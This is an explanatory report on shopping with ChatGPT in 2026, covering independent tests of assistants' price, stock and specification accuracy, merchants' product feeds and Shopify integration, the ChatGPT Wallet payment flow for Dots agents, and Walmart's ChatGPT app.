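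The researchers then checked 38 apparent disagreements between the assistants by hand. Ten involved a wrong number for the right company, and six involved a different company with the same name. In another 17, the assistants quoted different plans or billing periods. Many of the brands sold subscriptions, so the study is less informative about products such as shoes or blenders. But it shows why a shopper should ask ChatGPT for the source of a price and open it.

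Stock was a bigger problem than price in an earlier test. Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Copilot on 100 products, with five steps for each product. In one step, the assistants had to say whether the product could reach a US address by a given date and give the retailer, stock status, price and shipping estimate. They failed this step 52.7% of the time.

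The most common error across the whole test was the wrong product variant, such as a different size, shade or formulation, which the researchers recorded 234 times. When this happened early in a conversation, it often affected later steps because the assistant went on to describe and price the wrong item.

These results need some discounting. Smarter Sorting sells product data, which it says the assistants need. Its pass mark was strict, and half the products were in categories where safety or other regulations make the details harder to get right. It also published the test in January 2026, before the relaunch, and ChatGPT was one of the stronger performers. The availability figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT gets stock wrong now, but such errors are plausible because stock can change within minutes.

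### Independent tests of specifications and fit

Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, looked for recommendations that broke an explicit requirement. They took 149 requests from Reddit users who wanted a car with a particular drivetrain or transmission, and had seven AI models answer each request three times. They then checked the recommended cars against government records and manufacturers' specifications. Of GPT-5's 447 answers, they confirmed that 80 met the requirement and found none that broke it.

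This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the researchers could not reach either verdict on the other 367. Many answers did not identify the exact version of the car, and in other cases the records were inconclusive. A buyer would have the same difficulty and would need the year and trim to establish, for example, whether a Toyota RAV4 has all-wheel drive. The researchers also used the model without ChatGPT's shopping interface.

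Consumer Reports found obvious mistakes when it had ChatGPT recommend and compare cars. Its reporter Keith Barry asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the most reliable three-row SUV, then asked them to compare each suggestion with an alternative. ChatGPT recommended a Lexus TX350h, which does not exist, and a 2026 Cadillac XT6, although Cadillac had discontinued the XT6 in the United States in 2025. One of its charts used the previous year's Hyundai Palisade and showed the wrong car for the Toyota Land Cruiser. ChatGPT took some specifications from a website that advertised itself as a church, a clothing shop and a pawn shop, among other things.

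This was one reporter's trial, so it gives no error rate. The results improved greatly when Barry told ChatGPT to cite only primary sources, such as manufacturers' websites.

Even when its facts are accurate, ChatGPT can recommend the wrong product if the shopper leaves out a requirement. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the payments company Visa tested this with 22 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Each agent made 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Another AI agent played the shopper. It had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window or compatibility with a child's games console, but volunteered only some of them, so the shopping agent had to find out the rest.

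The agents bought a suitable product about 57% of the time. An OpenAI agent succeeded 64% of the time and ranked sixth, while the two best, from Google and Meta, reached 82%. Each agent made so few trips that small gaps between them mean little. Visa's test was also more demanding than an ordinary chat, where a person looking at a comparison table can reject a bad suggestion before buying.

### What to check before buying

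Shoppers can catch most of these errors quickly on the merchant's website. OpenAI advises them to confirm the final price, availability, any size or colour options, and the return and warranty policies. The checks below start with the product's identity because the others depend on it.

1. Match the full model number on the merchant's page with the manufacturer's. Check the year, size and version too, since ChatGPT's title may omit them.
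2. Look up the one or two specifications that would rule the product out, such as the width of a washing machine or the port on a charger. Use the manufacturer's website for this.
3. Open the list of merchants and compare the totals at checkout for the two or three cheapest, including shipping, tax and fees. A price far below the rest may mean a used item, an old listing or a fraudulent shop.
4. Confirm that the exact version is in stock and will arrive in time.
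5. Read the return policy and the warranty. For an expensive item, also read some of the negative reviews in full.

Asking ChatGPT whether its recommendation was right is less likely to reveal a mistake than checking a manufacturer's specification sheet or an independent review. Hallak and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its own choice of car beside one mentioned by Reddit users, without saying which was which. It consistently picked the Reddit users' car in only 26 of 402 comparisons. Its own choices may often have been better, but the result also means that a model seldom reverses its recommendation when asked to judge it.

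## How shops get their products into ChatGPT

ChatGPT can get data about a product in four ways. A merchant can send OpenAI a product feed directly or have a software provider such as Salesforce or Stripe send it. Shopify passes on its merchants' data through Shopify Catalog. ChatGPT also searches the open web, where it can find product pages without the merchant doing anything. A shop that sends a feed may still turn up through its web pages. Some of the wrong prices and sizes that shoppers see start with this data.

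### From checkout to product discovery

The Agentic Commerce Protocol is a common format for the messages that merchants and AI assistants exchange about products and orders. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Agentic Commerce*, a merchant offering Instant Checkout had to set up a product feed, a payment connection, and an order connection for sending ChatGPT the shipping options, tax and total.

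In March 2026, OpenAI extended the protocol to product discovery, when people are still deciding what to buy. The feed then became the protocol's main part. Seven large retailers, including Target and Best Buy, had connected by the launch. OpenAI also plans to use the protocol for personalisation, local availability and delivery estimates.

Merchants that use a provider to build their product feed may still have to wait for access. For example, the e-commerce software company commercetools offers a module that prepares the feed and checks stock, but its clients also need a place in OpenAI's merchant programme, which has had a waitlist.

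### Who can send a feed

In summer 2026, OpenAI accepted feeds only from approved partners. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* reported that applicants were still on a waitlist in September and that OpenAI was planning a self-service platform for later in the year. Sellers on Shopify and Etsy did not need to apply because OpenAI already had their catalogues.

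OpenAI opened the self-service route on 10 November with the beta release of Business Hub, where companies manage how they appear in ChatGPT. Business Hub was free at launch, according to *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* (Kanchwala, 2026). By 4 December, a merchant could use it to claim its business, verify its identity, choose the countries and currencies it sells in, and upload its products, according to OpenAI's *Submit product feeds*.

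OpenAI bans some products from feeds, including alcohol, nicotine, weapons, adult content and prescription-only medicines. Merchants are responsible for leaving them out. If they don't, OpenAI can remove the product or stop showing the seller in ChatGPT.

### What a feed contains

A feed is essentially a large table with one row for each item a customer can buy. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* requires nine basic fields in every row. Its example is a trail running shoe from an invented brand, Northline.

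| Field | What the merchant enters | Example for size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| `item_id` | A permanent ID for this exact item | TRAIL-BLK-10 |
| `title` | The product's name, including the variant | Trail running shoes, black, size 10 |
| `description` | A factual description | Waterproof, with a rubber outsole |
| `url` | The product page, with the variant selected | The page for black, size 10 |
| `brand` | The brand shown on that page | Northline |
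| `seller_name` | The business making the offer | Northline Outdoor |
| `image_url` | A direct link to the main picture | A picture of the black shoe |
| `availability` | In stock, out of stock, pre-order, backorder or unknown | in_stock |
| `price` | The regular price and its currency | 79.99 USD |

Every row also needs the country of the shop and the countries it sells to. OpenAI treats standard uploads as meant for the United States whatever these fields contain, and a merchant needs OpenAI's confirmation before using other markets. Choosing Canada in Business Hub may therefore not make a Canadian shop's products appear in Canada.

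The optional fields include material, size, returns, shipping and reviews. Leaving them blank is usually safe, but a blank condition field may lead OpenAI to treat a used item as new. A blank shipping price means the cost is unknown, not that delivery is free.

Merchants can also supply a GTIN, the number under a product's barcode, which identifies the same item across different shops. Its last digit is a check that reveals any single mistyped digit. OpenAI's sample number is 09506000134352. To check it, the merchant multiplies the digits before the final 2 alternately by 3 and 1, from right to left, and adds the results, which gives 78. The final digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten, so 2 is correct.

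Three settings control where OpenAI may use each product:

- Search is on by default. Turning it off makes the product ineligible for ChatGPT's shopping results and for checkout. Leaving it on does not guarantee that ChatGPT will show the product.
- Advertising is off by default in an ordinary feed, unless the merchant has set a different default for the whole feed. Feeds created in OpenAI's Ads Manager work the other way round and include every product that the merchant has not excluded, according to OpenAI's *Create campaigns from product feeds*.
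- Checkout is off by default. A merchant can turn it on only if search is also on and OpenAI has separately enabled a checkout connection.

### Two sizes of one shoe

The shoe in OpenAI's example comes in black, in sizes 10 and 11. Both sizes cost $79.99, but only size 10 is in stock. The merchant sends a row for each size, with its own ID, link and stock status. Both rows have the same group ID, TRAIL, so OpenAI can recognise them as one product. Each row also needs a field confirming that the product has variants and another giving the colour and size.

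If the rows are correct, ChatGPT has the information to show one shoe in two sizes and to tell someone who wears an 11 that their size is out of stock. OpenAI explains how it reads the fields but not exactly how they affect the product card, so the results below are likely rather than confirmed.

| Mistake | What the shopper would probably see |
|---|---|
| One row for the whole shoe, marked in stock | Size 11 seems available until the shopper reaches the merchant's website |
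| No field confirming that there are variants | Two nearly identical shoes, or one shoe with no choice of size |
| The size 11 row links to size 10 | The wrong size already selected on the merchant's page |
| A price of 7999 USD | A running shoe for $7,999 |
| A sale price of $59.99 left in after the sale | $59.99 in ChatGPT and $79.99 at checkout |
| A sale price missing during the sale | A shoe that looks $20 dearer than it is |

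OpenAI uses two price formats, so a merchant can easily list a $79.99 shoe at $7,999 by mistake. In an uploaded file, the merchant writes the price as 79.99. In OpenAI's API, which lets the merchant's software send data directly, the same price is a whole number of cents, 7999. "Price" also means the regular price in the file but the current sale price in the API.

A mistake like this may reach shoppers, since OpenAI does not promise to reject every invalid value. It does reject rows whose availability status is missing or unrecognised. Merchants should also check the example in OpenAI's documentation before copying it, because in late November its two shoe rows still lacked the country fields that the same page required.

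### Keeping prices and stock up to date

In July 2026 OpenAI recommended that shops upload their entire feed once a day and use the API for changes in between. A shop that sold out of a product at noon could report it without waiting for the next day's upload. Shops could submit promotions, such as a percentage discount or free shipping, only through the API.

Many merchants could not follow this advice. Productsup's *OpenAI Product Feed*, a guide from a company that manages feeds for merchants, reports that OpenAI had withdrawn the API for main product feeds until at least late 2026. OpenAI was accepting those feeds by SFTP, a secure file transfer method. In *How can merchants enable product feed API access?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an approved merchant with SFTP access asked how to get API access as well, because OpenAI's instructions did not explain it. Another version of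 those instructions, OpenAI's *Get started*, mentions the API only for promotions.

OpenAI now takes full files by SFTP, from a web address it can read, or by manual upload. Each new file replaces the last, so a merchant can remove a product by leaving it out. OpenAI advises uploading "at least" daily, which seems to allow a merchant without the API to shorten the delay by uploading more often. A small shop that uploads by hand is more likely to fall behind. In Ads Manager, products expire after two weeks unless the merchant uploads them again.

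### What changed in the specification during 2026

In July OpenAI renamed many of the fields. Lengow's *Major Updates to the ChatGPT (OpenAI) Product Feed Specification* (2026) explains that `id` became `item_id`, `link` became `url` and `image_link` became `image_url`. OpenAI also dropped the fields for stock quantity and estimated delivery, and added new ones for variants, returns, countries and advertising. Lengow, a feed management company like Productsup, told its clients to check that their data still went to the right fields.

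OpenAI continued to accept some old field names, including `id`, but `link` and `image_link` are not on its November list of accepted alternatives. A web address and an image are compulsory, so a feed that still uses those two names may no longer meet the requirements.

If a product feed contains both the old search setting, `enable_search`, and the new one, `is_eligible_search`, OpenAI follows the old one. A merchant who turns on the new setting may not notice that the old one still keeps the product out of the results.

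The July update included start and end dates for sales. By November OpenAI was warning merchants that they had to update the price themselves when a sale began or ended, because these dates did not schedule the change. The country fields were optional in OpenAI's specification of 5 November but compulsory by 17 November.

Advice from feed companies can lag behind or conflict with these changes. Productsup recommends including customers' questions and full reviews, which it says make products more likely to appear in relevant answers. OpenAI's November specification excludes both from ordinary product feeds and accepts only the average rating and number of reviews. A merchant should fill in the required fields first and ask OpenAI before spending time on the others.

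### How many results come from feeds

Feeds seem to have become much more important in July 2026. The marketing firm Profound runs its customers' questions on ChatGPT every day and uses the network data to infer where each recommended product came from. Its report *ChatGPT 5.6 has transformed Shopping mode*, published on 3 September, says that the share of recommended products coming from what the firm calls feed-integrated sources rose from 8.26% to 61.54% on 10 July, and was about 65% by September.

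The July analysis covered 1,757,723 runs of Profound's questions. In a second sample of 97,725 runs, from 1 July to 24 August, feeds overtook web search only in August. The two results are compatible because the second sample groups the runs by month. If the share for feeds was about 8% for nine days and about 62% for the other 22, it would average 46% for July.

Profound attributes the jump to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on 9 July. The timing supports this, but Search Engine Journal notes that OpenAI had not confirmed the connection and that its release notes listed no shopping changes for those days. OpenAI has not published its own figures on how often ChatGPT uses feeds.

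The change coincided with large swings in how often individual shops appeared. Of 687 Profound customers whose products ChatGPT had been showing regularly, 450 lost at least a third of their visibility within days and 67 gained at least a third. Recommendations also became more concentrated, with the ten most common merchants' share of references rising from 22.5% to 41.8% and the number of different merchants falling from 13,524 to 10,607.

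Profound built a statistical model in which the shift from web search to feeds accounted for 83% of the variation in those visibility changes. But the model included only the 517 customers with large swings, and leaving out the 170 with small ones probably made the fit look better. Profound also cannot rule out that another change to ChatGPT on the same day contributed to the swings.

Profound has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, and its article urges merchants to connect a feed. The questions come from its paying customers, so the 65% may not hold for ordinary shoppers. The size of the jump also depends on the measure. In a study of about a million product offers in June, Profound put the recent share from feeds at roughly 20%, well above the 8.26% it later reported for just before the change.

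Profound goes beyond its data when it warns that ChatGPT will not consider brands without an integrated feed for 65% of recommendations. A shoe brand with no feed of its own, for example, can still appear through a retailer that stocks its shoes and sends ChatGPT a feed. The risk is greatest for a shop that sells its own products only on its own website.

### When a product is listed but does not appear

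Gara Moto, a motorcycle parts shop with about 21,000 active products, lost its place in ChatGPT's shopping results even though its products were in Shopify Catalog. The owner documented the problem in *Merchant present and ranking in Global Catalog* (2026), a post on Shopify's developer forum. ChatGPT sent the shop between three and eleven visits a day until 24 July. The next day, those visits dropped to almost nothing and stayed there for a month, while the shop's other sources of customers held up.

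Three orders in July came through web addresses with a tag showing that the customers had come from the product feed. A single ChatGPT order on 24 August had no feed tag, so the buyer had probably followed an ordinary web link. ChatGPT could evidently still find the shop's website, and the fault was confined to the feed.

The owner then searched for one motorcycle tyre in Shopify's catalogue and in ChatGPT. In Shopify's catalogue, Gara Moto's listing came fourth out of 20, in stock at $133.99. ChatGPT returned ten merchants, including several Shopify stores, but not Gara Moto, although its price would have been the second lowest. A search by GTIN returned only one seller, another Shopify store. A low ranking could explain why Gara Moto was missing from the ten merchants, but is unlikely to explain why it was missing from the GTIN search. The shop's data was most likely lost somewhere between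 Shopify and ChatGPT's shopping index.

The cause is less certain. The owner suspected OpenAI's July changes to the specification, which came a few days before the visits stopped. Another suspicion was a hidden rule on delivery areas, because the shop did not ship to Louisiana, Alaska or Hawaii. But the shop's delivery policy had not changed since June, so such a rule could explain the lost visits only if it was new. The release of GPT-5.6 is an unlikely cause, because feed orders arrived on 12 and 19 July. ChatGPT told the owner that the shop was missing from its shopping inventory, but a chatbot's account of its own systems is weak evidence.

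Neither company took charge of the problem. Shopify's support staff said the products were reaching ChatGPT but could not provide proof, and suggested contacting OpenAI. OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* says the company's support team cannot manage a merchant's Shopify catalogue and refers merchants to Shopify for guidance. On 26 August the shop was still missing. A merchant can check its own settings, but it needs Shopify to confirm what was sent and OpenAI to confirm what was accepted. The owner's best option was to give Shopify a precise example, including the GTIN and the date the visits stopped, and ask it to raise the matter with OpenAI.

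Merchants who send their own feeds can fix more problems themselves. OpenAI says feeds usually fail because of missing required fields, outdated field names or badly formatted values. It suggests testing about 100 products before sending the whole catalogue. If a provider prepares the file, the provider may have to correct how it converts the merchant's data.

A shop may mistake a processing delay for a failed upload. OpenAI says that Ads Manager takes from a few minutes to a few hours to process a feed and lists any errors in the upload history. HighView Apps, which sells software for exporting these feeds, reports in *How to Upload a ChatGPT Product Feed From Shopify* that during the beta, products sometimes took several days to appear and shops had no tools for finding out why an upload failed.

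### Choosing between a feed, Shopify and the open web

A direct feed gives a merchant the most control. The merchant can specify each variant, correct a price without waiting for ChatGPT to revisit the page, and switch off individual products. But someone has to maintain the file and keep up with OpenAI's changes. Judging by Profound's figures, a feed is worth that work for a large retailer that does not use Shopify, even if the true share of results from feeds is well below 65%.

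A shop's web pages still matter when it has a feed. In Profound's June study, 76% of the offers from 150 merchants with feeds came from their product pages. That share has probably fallen since July, but the two sources also supplied different information. Three-quarters of the offers taken from web pages included delivery information, compared with 4% of those from feeds. Feed offers always included the brand, which web offers lacked. Nearly all the feed offers appeared in first place. Profound attributes this to their fuller data but did not test that explanation, and merchants with feeds may simply be larger shops that would have ranked well anyway.

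Shopify Catalog is the easiest route for shops already on Shopify. In March 2026, Shopify turned on its connection to AI assistants by default for eligible stores, which can choose which assistants they sell through, according to eCommerce Fastlane (2026). Profound estimates that Shopify accounted for about 35% of feed results in July, so many small shops already have a way into the feed. But merchants cannot see whether their products arrived, a problem Gara Moto encountered. Merchants can check by searching ChatGPT for a few of their products every month and watching for a sudden drop in tagged visits.

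Relying on the open web costs a merchant nothing extra but leaves it dependent on other companies' data. *ChatGPT Searches Google Shopping to Create its Recommendations* (McKenzie, January 2026) cited several investigations suggesting that ChatGPT used Google Shopping to put together its product results. If so, an error in a shop's Google listing could reappear in ChatGPT, where the merchant cannot correct it directly.

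Business Hub has made a direct feed a realistic option for small shops outside Shopify and Etsy. A shop with a few dozen products whose prices rarely change can upload a file by hand, then upload a new one whenever something sells out. A shop with thousands of products or frequent sales would do better to automate the feed or pay a provider, because outdated prices mislead shoppers.

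## Buying on the merchant's website

Since March 2026, shoppers who start a purchase in ChatGPT have usually completed it on the merchant's website. In November 2026, OpenAI also began letting some subscribers in the United States have an AI agent go to the merchant's website and buy for them.

### From the product card to the order

Suppose ChatGPT recommends a 30-litre rucksack for $80. The shopper opens the product card, picks one of the merchants in the panel and follows the link. The choice of merchant determines the delivery time, return policy and customer service as well as the price. A shop with a branch nearby can be worth a few dollars more if the product may need a repair or an exchange.

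The merchant's page should open with the green 30-litre version of the rucksack selected. If it opens on the 20-litre version instead, the photo may look the same. It is best to check which version is selected before adding it to the basket, since some baskets show only a small picture and a shortened name.

The price may have changed too. If a sale ended that morning, the page might show $95 and the checkout might add $7 for shipping, for a total of $102 before tax. The shopper can go back to the chat and try the next merchant on the list, which may now be cheaper.

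The shopper then pays by any method the merchant accepts, and the merchant sends the confirmation. A shopper whose parcel is late has to contact the merchant, not OpenAI.

### Shopify stores inside ChatGPT

A Shopify merchant's store opens within ChatGPT only in the mobile app. On a computer, it opens in a separate browser tab, Shopify told Digital Commerce 360. Either way, the shopper is on the merchant's website, with its design and checkout. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Shopify's Mani Fazeli described the arrangement as having "the merchant's brand front and center".

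The merchant's website handles the entire purchase, although on a phone it can look like paying inside ChatGPT. In-app browsers often don't share logins with the phone's usual browser, so a regular customer may have to log in again to use a saved address or loyalty points. Apple Pay and similar services avoid most of the typing if the merchant accepts them.

Shopify announced Agentic Storefronts, its system for selling through AI assistants, in December 2025, and merchants can take part without building a ChatGPT app, according to Digiday. eCommerce Fastlane's *Shopify Agentic Storefronts* explains that merchants have no checkout switch for ChatGPT because customers always pay on the merchant's store.

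Shopify merchants can still take payment inside some other assistants, though not through this system in ChatGPT. According to Pasilobus' *Your Shopify Store Is Now Inside ChatGPT*, updated in September 2026, shoppers can pay within Google's AI Mode and Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Meta's AI services if the merchant turns on Shopify's direct checkout.

The Paypers reports that Shopify synchronises prices and stock across the assistants in real time. If ChatGPT uses the new data promptly, shoppers should less often find a different price or a sold-out item at the checkout.

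### How a merchant knows that ChatGPT sent the customer

Shopify's admin, where merchants run their stores, labels orders that came through ChatGPT. The links from ChatGPT also contain UTM parameters, tags at the end of a web address that analytics software uses to record where a visitor came from. eCommerce Fastlane advises merchants who use other analytics software to check that the tags reach it before measuring anything.

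Agentic Storefronts also has its own page in the admin. Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* says merchants can use the page to track their performance on each major AI service, see which queries their products rank for and get suggestions for improving their product data.

These records work best when the shopper clicks and buys in one visit. If someone opens the rucksack's page on a phone, then later types the shop's name into a laptop and buys it there, the shop will probably record the order as a direct visit or a search, although ChatGPT found the product. The labels can also give ChatGPT too much credit, because a regular customer who would have bought the rucksack anyway counts the same as a new one.

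### What merchants gained and shoppers lost

The biggest practical gain for merchants over Instant Checkout, which took one item per purchase, is that shoppers can buy several items in one order on the merchant's website. Suppose a lamp costs $25, its bulb costs $12, and the shop charges $6 for shipping on orders under $35. Buying them separately would cost $49 before tax, while a single order would cost $37 because it qualifies for free shipping.

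Merchants also control the payment methods, discounts and loyalty schemes on their own websites. Such control still affects which AI companies they work with. According to Forrester, Gap's chief technology officer told CNBC that Google's rival standard gives merchants more control over the shopping experience than OpenAI's does.

Merchants get more customer data when shoppers buy on their websites, but the gain is easy to exaggerate. With Instant Checkout, ChatGPT already sent the merchant the details needed to fulfil the order. On its own website, the merchant can also see what else the shopper looked at and whether they abandoned a basket, and it can ask them to open an account or sign up for emails.

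Buying became slower for shoppers, who may now have to find the right size again, close a pop-up, log in and type an address. They may also discover only at the end, after several minutes, that the item costs more than ChatGPT said.

Few people had used Instant Checkout, and the merchant's website was probably better for shoppers with a discount code or several things to buy.

### Sending a Dot to buy something

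On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which uses AI agents called Dots to do some of the extra steps for the shopper. OpenAI introduced Dots at its DevDay 2026 conference as personal assistants that keep working between chats. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, where it can open websites and fill in forms.

A purchase through Wallet takes place on the merchant's ordinary website. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describes the payment, which works like this:

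1. The user adds a card to Wallet. This is necessary only once.
2. The user asks a Dot to buy something, and the Dot prepares the order.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
4. The user approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.
5. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
6. The Dot enters the token on the merchant's payment page, and the network charges the real card.

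The user keeps the card's usual rewards and its protection for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wallet also records what the user allowed the agent to buy. The record could help a user whose Dot bought something else. It is less helpful if the user approved the wrong size without noticing, and they would then have to rely on the merchant's return policy.

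The review screen is therefore the last good chance to catch a mistake. The screen shows the total, so a changed price should be obvious. A wrong variant is harder to spot, and the agents in Visa's test often failed to buy a suitable product. For clothes or anything with several similar models, the user should also open the product page before approving.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls the product the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. That combination may be new, but Visa had already announced in December 2025 that its pilots with other companies had completed hundreds of payments by agents, according to Forrester's timeline.

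A Dot may also be able to use the shopper's account with a merchant. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that, with permission, a Dot can fill in logins saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. Using the account could preserve the saved address and loyalty points that an in-app browser may lose.

The merchant remains the seller, so it handles cancellations and refunds, while the card issuer handles disputes. In a survey of 2,000 American adults, 31% did not know who was responsible when an AI purchase went wrong (cited in Pincovski, 2026, *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders*). Spreedly, which sells payment software to merchants, commissioned the survey.

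Dots can also help after a purchase. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot detects the drop and checks the shop's price-match policy. Once the user approves, it starts a refund request, which the shop can grant or refuse.

### Who can use ChatGPT Wallet

At launch, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could use Wallet, and they had to be 18 or over and have an eligible card issued there. Pro costs at least $100 a month, so most American users could not try it. On 2 December, Keverenge reported that US subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, could also use Wallet.

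OpenAI made Dots available to Plus subscribers worldwide on the same day but did not extend Wallet to other countries. A subscriber in Germany, for example, can ask a Dot to look for a rucksack but cannot pay for it through Wallet.

The card rules may also exclude people with the right subscription. Steele (2026) lists Visa, Mastercard and American Express in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Wallet accepts credit cards but not debit or virtual cards, according to a Korean summary of OpenAI's help page, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026).

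OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, according to CNBC, which Constantin cites. It may introduce a fee later. Chaya Nayak, who spoke to CNBC about the launch, leads the company's work on monetisation and payments. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) quotes her describing Wallet as the next step after helping people find products.

OpenAI also expects that users will eventually approve some purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product categories or time. A user might then let a Dot reorder coffee for up to $30 a month without asking. As of 2 December, users still had to approve every purchase. That requirement suits current attitudes. Pincovski reports that only 16% of consumers in research by Riskified, a fraud prevention company, were comfortable with an AI agent spending their money autonomously.

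### Why some websites block Dots

OpenAI warns that websites may unintentionally block agents' purchases. Many online shops have defences against automated visitors, such as programs that buy up scarce trainers or test stolen card numbers. A Dot is also automated, and it connects from a computer in the cloud instead of the customer's phone, so a firewall may block it before it reaches the checkout.

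A Dot that gets through still has to pass the merchant's fraud checks. These often look for signs such as an unfamiliar device or a card number new to the shop, and an honest purchase through Wallet could show both. The merchant may then decline the payment at once or cancel the order later. A user should wait for the merchant's confirmation before assuming the purchase succeeded, and check that the first order failed before trying again.

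In its Commerce Partner Playbook, a guide it published with Wallet, OpenAI asks merchants to make their firewalls recognise Web Bot Auth, a method by which agents digitally sign their requests so that websites can check who sent them. According to the Korean summary, OpenAI also asks merchants to have their fraud systems read user information in the Forwarded header, a part of a web request that can carry details about the person behind an intermediary.

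The signature can show that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but the merchant still has to decide whether to accept the order. Many merchants leave such decisions to outside software. Merchants that use Spreedly's payment software can now use Riskified's tools to set rules for approving an agent's order, declining it or asking for more verification. OpenAI is working with Riskified and three other fraud prevention companies, as well as the payment providers Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe.

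Wallet also arrived shortly before the busiest shopping days of the year, when fraud systems are under more pressure. Over the long Thanksgiving weekend of 2025, Spreedly recorded 20% more payment attempts per day than on a typical November day and 31% more declines for suspected fraud, so the share of attempts declined for that reason was about 9% higher. These figures cover payments in general and predate Wallet, so they don't show how often merchants turn Dots away.

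Other companies block agents deliberately. Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, according to CNBC, and had already moved to block Meta's Muse assistant in October. It did so despite announcing a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February. United Airlines announced on 11 November that it would block agents from booking tickets. Steele reports that United's policy also covers agents that reach it through travel agencies and comparison sites, so a Dot isn't allowed to book United tickets through those sites either.

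Amazon blocks outside shopping agents but runs one of its own. Its Buy For Me agent buys goods from other merchants' websites with the customer's Amazon address and card, and Forrester notes that merchants reacted badly to it. Amazon's wish to keep control over its customers is a likely reason for blocking outside agents. A Dot that goes straight to one product gives a large retailer little chance to show advertisements or suggest other products.

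Better technical standards will help with accidental blocks but not with deliberate ones. Shoppers whose Dot is blocked can still buy the item themselves on the merchant's website.

### ChatGPT Wallet compared with Instant Checkout

Both methods let someone approve a purchase in ChatGPT, and the merchant is the seller in both. The methods differ mainly in where the checkout runs.

| | Instant Checkout | Dot with ChatGPT Wallet |
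|---|---|---|
| Who runs the checkout | ChatGPT showed it and sent the order to the merchant | The merchant runs it on its website, and the Dot fills it in |
| Card details | The merchant received an encrypted token for one purchase | The Dot and the merchant receive only a substitute card number |
| What the merchant must build | A product feed, an order connection and a payment connection | No new checkout, but firewalls and fraud checks may need changes |
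| Basket | Usually one item | Whatever the merchant's website allows |
| OpenAI's fee | 4% for Shopify merchants, as reported by The Information | None for now |

OpenAI promises to keep the user's card details from the agent and the merchant. The user still gives OpenAI the card number when adding the card to Wallet. Instant Checkout already kept the number from the merchant, so only the protection from the agent is new. Without it, the agent might type the real number into a fraudulent website.

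In its launch announcement for Instant Checkout, OpenAI said that merchants already using Stripe could accept agents' payments with "as little as one line of code". That code handled only the payment. Merchants with other payment providers had to support either Stripe's payment tokens or a separate part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

OpenAI says Wallet lets businesses accept payments through their existing systems, but Pogorelec argues that merchants will have to do most of the adjusting. A shop needs no new payment page, but one with strict defences may have to change its settings and test them with its fraud prevention company.

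Wallet avoids several problems that held back Instant Checkout. The merchant's website calculates sales tax, applies discounts and combines items in one order, and OpenAI does not have to connect each shop individually. However, the agent must be able to navigate a website designed for people, and the merchant must allow it access. For a simple purchase, a shopper who already has the right page open may finish sooner without the Dot.

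## Buying through Walmart's and other retailers' apps in ChatGPT

A retailer that wants to give shoppers more than a link can build a ChatGPT app. Walmart's ChatGPT app runs on its shopping assistant, Sparky, which Walmart has also offered on its website and in its phone app since 2025.

### How an app differs from a link

A link takes the shopper to the retailer's website, while a retailer's app keeps the shopper in ChatGPT. The retailer controls what the app shows, including which products appear and in what order. It also keeps the basket and usually takes the payment.

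ChatGPT still determines whether to suggest a Walmart product. Walmart's Daniel Danker told the Morgan Stanley conference on 4 March 2026 that he expected Walmart to come up often because of its range, prices, delivery speed and reputation. Once the shopper taps a Walmart item, Sparky selects what to show next based on the customer's past purchases, including those in Walmart's physical stores. Danker also expects Walmart's advertising business to carry over.

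It makes sense to finish comparing retailers before opening Walmart's app in ChatGPT. ChatGPT can put blenders from several retailers in one table, but Sparky is meant to sell products from Walmart and its marketplace sellers.

An app is most useful when choosing the right product takes a few questions. Danker gives an example from Sparky in Walmart's own app. A customer who needs tyres rarely remembers the size, so Sparky asks what car they drive, whether they want one tyre or four, and whether they can wait until tomorrow. If they can't wait, it shows the tyres in stock at the local store. ChatGPT could also ask about the car, but Walmart is better placed to know what its stores have in stock.

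Danker was less convincing when he complained that links take people to a different site that first asks them to accept cookies. An app that asks shoppers to link an account also interrupts them, and for a single purchase, logging in may take longer than dismissing a cookie notice. Links have also become less disruptive since he spoke, because Shopify stores now open in a window within ChatGPT on phones.

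### What Walmart promised and what it launched

Suppose ChatGPT suggests a tub of protein powder from Walmart. As Danker described the coming app, the shopper taps the tub, Sparky opens inside the chat, and the powder goes into their Walmart basket with the milk and bananas already there. The shopper can pay in the chat or finish the order the next day in Walmart's own app.

The app launched on 24 March, and OpenAI confirmed the main parts of this description but not all of it.

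| Part of the purchase | Danker's promise on 4 March | Status at launch or later |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Tapping a Walmart item opens Sparky in ChatGPT | OpenAI and Walmart confirmed a Walmart app backed by Sparky |
| Account | The customer is logged in | OpenAI confirmed account linking |
| Basket | Items from the whole week go into one order | The Paypers reported it, but OpenAI did not list it |
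| Membership | Members get their usual prices and fees | OpenAI confirmed support for loyalty but named no benefits |
| Suggestions | Sparky proposes items to add | OpenAI did not mention them |
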